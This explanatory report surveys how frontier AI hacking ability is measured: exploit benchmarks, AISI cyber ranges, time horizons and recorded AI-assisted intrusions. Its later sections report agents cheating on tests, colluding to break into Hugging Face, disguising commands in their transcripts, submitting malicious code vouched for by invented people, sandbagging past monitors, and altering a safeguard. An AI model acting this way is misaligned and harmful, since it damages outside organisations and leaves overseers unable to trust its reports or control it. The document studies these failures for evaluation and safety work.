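GPT-5.5's score almost doubled from May to June, so the settings matter a great deal. The June score equals 233 successes out of 898 tasks but doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 869, which suggests that the June run used the original set of 898 tasks.

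That summer, agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into another company's systems. For its August comparison, OpenAI ran every model on a new implementation of ExploitGym in isolated environments. By September it was using an updated version that keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing software during a run, partly to prevent cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 3.4 points between June and September, even though the model no longer had a time limit.

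The smaller number of tasks explains little of the gap. Even if GPT-5.5-Cyber had solved all 29 of the dropped tasks in June, removing them would lower its score only to 37.5%. To finish behind GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%, it would have to lose more than seven points, about twice what Sol lost. Losing internet access could account for some of that drop if the model had been downloading tools or published exploits. A stricter judge could too, since the judge in May rejected 43% of GPT-5.5's captured flags. It isn't clear which mattered most. The August ranking is the better guide because it compared the models on the same implementation, although OpenAI ran the tests itself.

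Comparisons between companies need similar care. OpenAI's September table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%, but the Fable score comes from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says that it lifted a six-hour limit for Astra and Sol, but that this hardly affects their scores because both are fast.

### How far up the ladder: ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is designed to show where a model gets stuck when it fails. It divides the work of exploiting each of 41 known V8 flaws into 16 steps, with V8's defences kept on. The agent receives the source code, a short description, the patch and working copies of V8. It isn't given an input that triggers the flaw, so it has to work one out from the patch.

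The early steps are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash. The agent then has to read and change memory inside V8's compartment, do the same outside it, and run code of its choice. Ordinary programs check each step, with no AI judge. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the compartment, the grader puts a random number there, and the exploit must return it. For the last step, the exploit must rename the running process to a random string, which a web page's JavaScript cannot do. The grader repeats these checks three times with different random values, so a memorised address or answer fails.

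An attempt ends after 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of hours because a time limit would penalise a model whose provider was slow that day.

In the May 2026 results, nearly every model reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 controlled memory inside the compartment on 12 flaws but never escaped it. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the standard set-up, though GPT-5.5 did once with OpenAI's own harness. A pass-or-fail test would have given Opus 4.7 a score of zero, the same as Haiku 4.5, which never got beyond triggering the flaw.

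### What several attempts add

Lee and Brumley credit a model with every step it completed in any of three attempts, and OpenAI's version of the test uses five. Such scores are close relatives of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which the previous section worked out for Heelan's kernel flaw. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

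If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester could truthfully report either 10% or 65% for this model.

Real attempts at a task are rarely independent, as results on SRE-Bench show. This benchmark tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Sol evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so retrying the ones it failed gains little.

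Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone developing an exploit against their own copy of a program can run the model all week and keep the one attempt that works. But the first failed attempt against a live server might crash it and alert the owner.

### A perfect score on old flaws

According to Penligent, the ExploitBench scores published with GPT-5.6 Sol in June were 73.5% for Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. These figures include partial credit, so a model that completes 8 of the 16 steps on a flaw gets half a mark for it. Mythos Preview's result in May would be 44% if only full exploits counted.

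On September 1, three and a half months after ExploitBench was published, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100% on it. This means Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts at each of the 41 tasks, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

OpenAI itself suspected contamination, which happens when a test's tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they exploited such flaws. In one example from the system card, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw catalogued in 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run its own code. The grader checks whether the code ran, not which flaw Astra used, so Astra got full credit for a run that ExploitGym's judge would have rejected.

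OpenAI then built a replacement benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says Sol's score is an artefact of the 300-turn limit and that the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is still more than three times that higher figure.

Astra's fall from 100% to 39% probably has causes besides contamination. The new score counts only exploits that run the attacker's code, with no partial credit. It also seems to be an average over attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. Some of the 20 may not be exploitable under the test's conditions, so the maximum may be below 100%. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during these runs, which it couldn't have learned from published accounts. This is good evidence that memory doesn't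 explain all of its success. The new set will also become contaminated as later models train on text that describes its flaws.

### Products with no planted flaw

The security company Irregular tests models against off-the-shelf software and hardware in a suite called FrontierCyber. The model receives a product and a goal that the testers can verify, such as reading data it has no permission to see. Nobody has planted a flaw in the product or prepared a route to the goal. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

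Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Among other flaws, Astra found a previously unknown memory error in a widely used open-source database. The error let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Astra also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

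Irregular sorts the challenges into four tiers by predicted difficulty:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol's success rate rose slightly at each step from Easy to Hard, so the lower three difficulty labels predicted almost nothing about its performance. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, though this may be due to chance. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges are in each of these tiers, but if they were equal in size, Astra's gap between Medium and Hard would be only six or seven challenges.

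The labels may also measure the wrong thing. People probably predict difficulty from a product's reputation and layers of defence, but the result depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. A model may therefore succeed on a Hard challenge because the product has an obvious mistake in a file that nobody has read for years, yet fail a Medium one because the product has no flaw that the model can reach. Models may also find different things hard than people do, as the FFmpeg flaw from the previous section suggests.

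The Elite tier has only seven challenges, and neither model solved any. If they were no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder. For Sol, the chance is 27%, which is too high to support a conclusion either way.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's finds was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the test ran with the browser's content sandbox switched off. OpenAI's own specialists did report a complete attack on a hardened browser, after giving Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to break a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

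Irregular also runs 22 smaller tasks, the Atomic Challenges, each of which tests one skill. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so those two groups of tasks can no longer measure improvement. On the third group, which tests evasion, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%.

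## Measuring a complete attack: cyber ranges, time horizons and recorded cases

A working exploit gets an intruder past one barrier, usually on one machine, but a complete intrusion takes several steps. The intruder first finds out which of the target's machines and services they can reach. Then they need a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The first machine rarely holds what they want, so they use it to collect more passwords, gain wider permissions and move to other machines until they reach their goal, such as a customer database or control of every account in the company.

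Long chains like this are fragile. An attack with 32 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success and no retries, would succeed only about 19% of the time. A real agent can retry a failed step or look for another route, so its success depends heavily on whether it notices the failure, keeps track of what it has learned and changes its plan. If the steps are again independent and can't be retried, a modest improvement in the chance of success at each one, from 96.3% to 98.4%, would double the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

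Testers measure this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack safely.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before their release, built the best-known range. It had been adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and barely represented the monitoring that real intruders face.

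AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must find machines, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far the agent got even when it fails.

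AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised them further.

The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The network has no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, relay a finding by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, that the attacks of early-2026 models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. On a range without defenders, an attack that a security team might have stopped early still gets full marks.

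Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a better result for a later checkpoint of the same model. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 and doesn't explain the difference. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski give the range result from that assessment.

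| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | | 31–83% |

The last column shows how little ten attempts can establish. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small sample. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

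(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 of 10 this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10 it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%, so the two ranges overlap widely. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's increase from 2 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

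Results from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April checkpoint never finished the attack, getting stuck among the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial machinery. The later checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

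### Where agents get stuck

The Last Ones has one network and one planned route, and AISI hasn't opened it to other researchers. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open alternative with more variety. One part tests whether an agent can break in, using 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other gives the agent a foothold and tests whether it can spread through eight simulated company networks, which contain 156 internal machines.

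GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the entry tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. The agents often overlooked hidden parts of websites, and their results varied from run to run.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agents hints. With the most generous hints, an agent inside a network learned how the machines were connected and which catalogued flaws they had. GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3% with more concrete hints. Finding the flaws is therefore only part of the difficulty. The agent also has to use them in a workable order, across machines it can reach only through other machines.

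Some of these networks have defences, including antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to access. The agents sometimes rewrote their attack code to get past a machine's defences, but they also accessed honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have acted on.

CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, has ten long scenarios that focus on planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

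### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and it then built several harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

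Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts, one each for the office, network management and research. The defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated administrator workstation, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. Unlike the builders of earlier ranges, AISI planted no route to the goal.

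Each model began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the password hash of the research group's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an intruder on a Windows network can often log in with it directly. AISI gave the models only this goal. They guessed how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test their guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

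In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

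A result like this can't be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 12 of 12 starts at 76%. The runs show that the model can beat Zero Energy reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could beat, because all 12 attacked the same one.

A mistake in the router's settings also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside this network, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the machines on its edge. These runs, like those on The Last Ones, therefore didn't test breaking into the network. AISI plans a version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

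Other conditions favoured the attacker. No security team watched the alerts, the machines lacked recent patches, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that many real company networks may be less secure than this one.

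AISI believes the models can do more than the runs showed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, a better harness or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI's view is reasonable for the models' technical skill, but it didn't test them against a company whose staff respond to alarms, and they might do worse there.

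### Time horizons

A cyber range can take months to build, so AISI tracks progress with a suite of shorter tasks, in which the model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It summarises the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the model may take more or less.

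The usual method fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), with *b* = β / ln 2.

Here *P* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. When *t* = *h*, *P* = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is 8 hours and β is 0.7. Each doubling of a task's length then roughly halves the odds of success, so the odds are even at 8 hours, about two to one in the model's favour at 4 hours, and about four to one at 2 hours. Four to one is an 80% chance, so the 80% horizon is about 2 hours. Setting *P* to 0.8 in the formula makes (*t*/*h*)^*b* equal to 1/4, which gives a *t* of 2.03 hours. If β were 1.4, the 80% horizon would be about 4 hours. An 8-hour horizon is therefore hard to interpret unless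 the success rate is reported with it.

AISI mostly reports the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the first rate the horizon grows nearly threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI derived from METR's results on general software tasks.

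AISI's suite then became too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model hardly ever fails, researchers can't tell at what task length its success rate starts to fall, so the estimated horizon could be far too low or far too high. AISI concluded only that both models were well above the earlier trend, and that it couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

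The token limit, one fortieth of the budget on The Last Ones, also affects the estimates. AISI says it can't calculate a horizon without the limit because the models succeed too often. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the resulting estimates understate what an attacker with more money could get from them.

The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Even so, the direction of the trend is clear, and progress in the models released since February has probably been faster than the 4.7-month figure implies. In December AISI called the pace since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

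### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by a model

Range results come from models working alone, with their safeguards off, on networks that nobody was defending, whereas in recorded attacks people direct models against the networks of real organisations.

Anthropic published the first detailed case in November 2025. Two months earlier it had detected a campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and got into a small number of them.

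Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of Anthropic's report, the agent scouted networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and documented what it had done. The human operators built the framework that coordinated the agent, deceived the model into believing it was doing defensive security testing, and stepped in at a few decision points during the campaign.

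They also had to check the model's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error within seconds, but someone has to try a stolen password to learn whether it is real, or read a file to learn whether it holds secrets.

Independent analysts found little that was technically new in the campaign, which used simple, mostly open-source tools. What was new was how the tools were coordinated and the volume of work. Woodward and Rogoyski are suspicious of such announcements more generally, arguing that laboratories under pressure to raise money have mixed product publicity with alarming statements about what their models can do.

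Another reason to treat the estimate of 80 to 90% with care is that it covers only tactical work, not designing the framework or deciding what the campaign was for. It also comes from the company whose model carried out the attack. GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model available in 2025 could do most of the routine labour of an intrusion, but weak evidence that the model could have carried out the campaign without capable people to set it up and direct it.

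### The ARTEX attacks of 2026

By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. In July, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free harness for security testing. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX contains no model. The user connects one, and ARTEX supplies a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

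According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that the attackers preferred DeepSeek's Flash models, which aren't the strongest available but are cheap, capable enough and showed no observable guardrails when a request looked like security testing.

In one early case, an attacker stole customer data from South Korean financial firms in late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server where the intruder had left an ARTEX installation and other files exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker, probably a financially motivated Chinese speaker, ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model to find flaws and break into services. The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might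 buy the data. The FBI estimated that about 67,000 people were affected.

The largest documented campaign began on October 17. Over 11 days, an espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecom providers. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes transcripts in which the operator gives instructions in Chinese at decision points. When one route failed, the agents tried another. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. The keys had probably not been changed since then, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. From there, the attackers reached the internal network.

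CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a figure of about 140 compromised targets, but this includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. Nine is the safer minimum, though the true number may well be much higher.

In one of these intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the whole budget for an attempt on The Last Ones. The comparison is rough, since an agent uses tokens each time it rereads its notes, but it suggests that AISI's budget is small by the standards of a state-backed attacker.

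A separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America shows where an agent saves time. According to the security company Kaspersky, as reported by Help Net Security, the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day scouting and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it took under an hour to move between machines, collect passwords and copy a database. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent.

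Most investigators emphasise speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that such attacks aren't necessarily new in kind and that organisations with good monitoring can still detect them. The FBI also says that ARTEX generates noisy traffic, but warns that some intruders have reached privileged accounts in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to act on an alert.

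On this evidence, attackers in 2026 were achieving far less than the best models did on Zero Energy. They mostly used known techniques against neglected systems, with a person in charge. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking by criminals or states. That could change even with no further progress in AI, if attackers gain access to models as strong as Astra that lack its safeguards.

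Several widely repeated claims about these attacks go further than the evidence. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the figure of more than 2,250 customer environments in the ConnectWise backup service compromise refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches, though some accounts say attackers gained access to them all. It also reports that Amazon, which recorded ARTEX agents at work on its decoy systems, couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. The model in GTG-1002 often invented results, so such claims need other evidence before they are counted as successes.

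AI's role is even less certain in the November 2026 attack that took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham saying that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI tools. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government had not named any tools and investigators had not finished their forensic work.

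## Why a test result can mislead, and tests that reached real systems

A laboratory has to judge a model before outsiders have used it, so it relies mainly on test scores rather than records of attacks. Test conditions can make those scores too low or too high.

### Scores that are too low

A tester can show that a model completed a task, but can't rule out that a better harness or prompt would have got more out of it. A small budget can also hide ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the recent V8 flaws, for example, more than doubled when it ran into fewer limits. AISI found that raising such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to improve. This could happen if newer models make better use of long runs, because a fixed limit would then hide more of their ability than it does for older models.

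Refusals also lower a score. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. If a tester gave both models hacking tasks without first reducing their refusals, the stronger model might well get the lower score. Testers therefore prefer versions that rarely refuse, and they switch off the cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. This measures skill better but removes protections while a capable agent is running.

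A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and that it evaded monitors built to catch it. Because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour, the experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag. But if a model did so unasked, its actions would reveal little, because a deliberate failure can look the same as a genuine one. Monitors therefore also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

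### Scores that are too high

Leaked answers probably contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The effect of having no defenders is harder to measure, because none of AISI's runs on Zero Energy included a security team for comparison.

Cheating is easier to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as pursuing a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI used an AI monitor to read the records of its cyber tests and found that all five models had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The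 monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks much depends on how each developer trains its models.

An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reads transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating hasn't inflated any result it has published. Asking the models can't replace this reading, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. But checking by hand is slow and can still leave a result unreliable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

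In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's own test systems by running code on an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In another case, far more agents looked for a similar shortcut and ended up breaking into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

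OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the research model. To see the models' full ability, the company ran them without the cyber classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky commands that it uses in its products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

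METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the safety organisation Redwood Research, traces the attack to tasks that had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could work out the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got the flag, so they set out to fool the judge.

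About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found some that identified it as outside their task and took part anyway. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to another explanation, that they were searching for datasets and solutions that might help with the tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that the agents expected, so the flags they already had would have passed and OpenAI would have recorded false successes.

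Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and realized the next day that its own agents were responsible for the breach.

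OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and they shut the service down. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the period from July 7 to 13. It relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though METR says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. About 7% of the transcripts were false in places because the agents recorded in them had disguised commands they ran, so anyone who checks a test by reading its records has to allow for false entries.

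After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. The company had never meant to release it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training, isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to every frontier reinforcement-learning run and evaluation. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded attack, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. A case in September was a better test because nobody had planned it. A model in training reached the live internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

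### Other tests that reached real organisations

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its cyber tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration mistake had left another company's test environment connected to the internet. The article also reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public, which the country's prime minister confirmed in September.

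AISI discovered its own case on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-range test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

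AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The set-up explains much of the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted area, and AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. But OpenAI points out that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Some agents also misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

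AISI now requires a reason for giving internet access to any test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution.

### A test of what a model does unasked

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to, so they give little warning of incidents like these. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack something outside its task. OpenAI placed a second flag, as a honeypot, in the test system surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. Reaching this flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so a model was unlikely to reach it by accident.

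OpenAI reported on September 1 that Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The system card, published two days later, gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning effort and reports that Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Neither model had its production safeguards. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

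That is a large improvement, but zero attacks in a test doesn't mean that the model will never attack. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Part of the reason is statistical. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each of *n* independent runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

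*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes 300 test runs without an incident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a model that carries out millions of tasks would cause tens of thousands of incidents.

This bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, which used two planted services and one kind of problem. In another OpenAI test, the model met a barrier such as an access error while doing office work. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI also simulated how the models would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks and by Sol in 73. In one flagged case, Astra altered a safeguard that would have stopped it from putting unreviewed code into a live system.

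### Evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises or suspects that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave well only because it expects someone to check.

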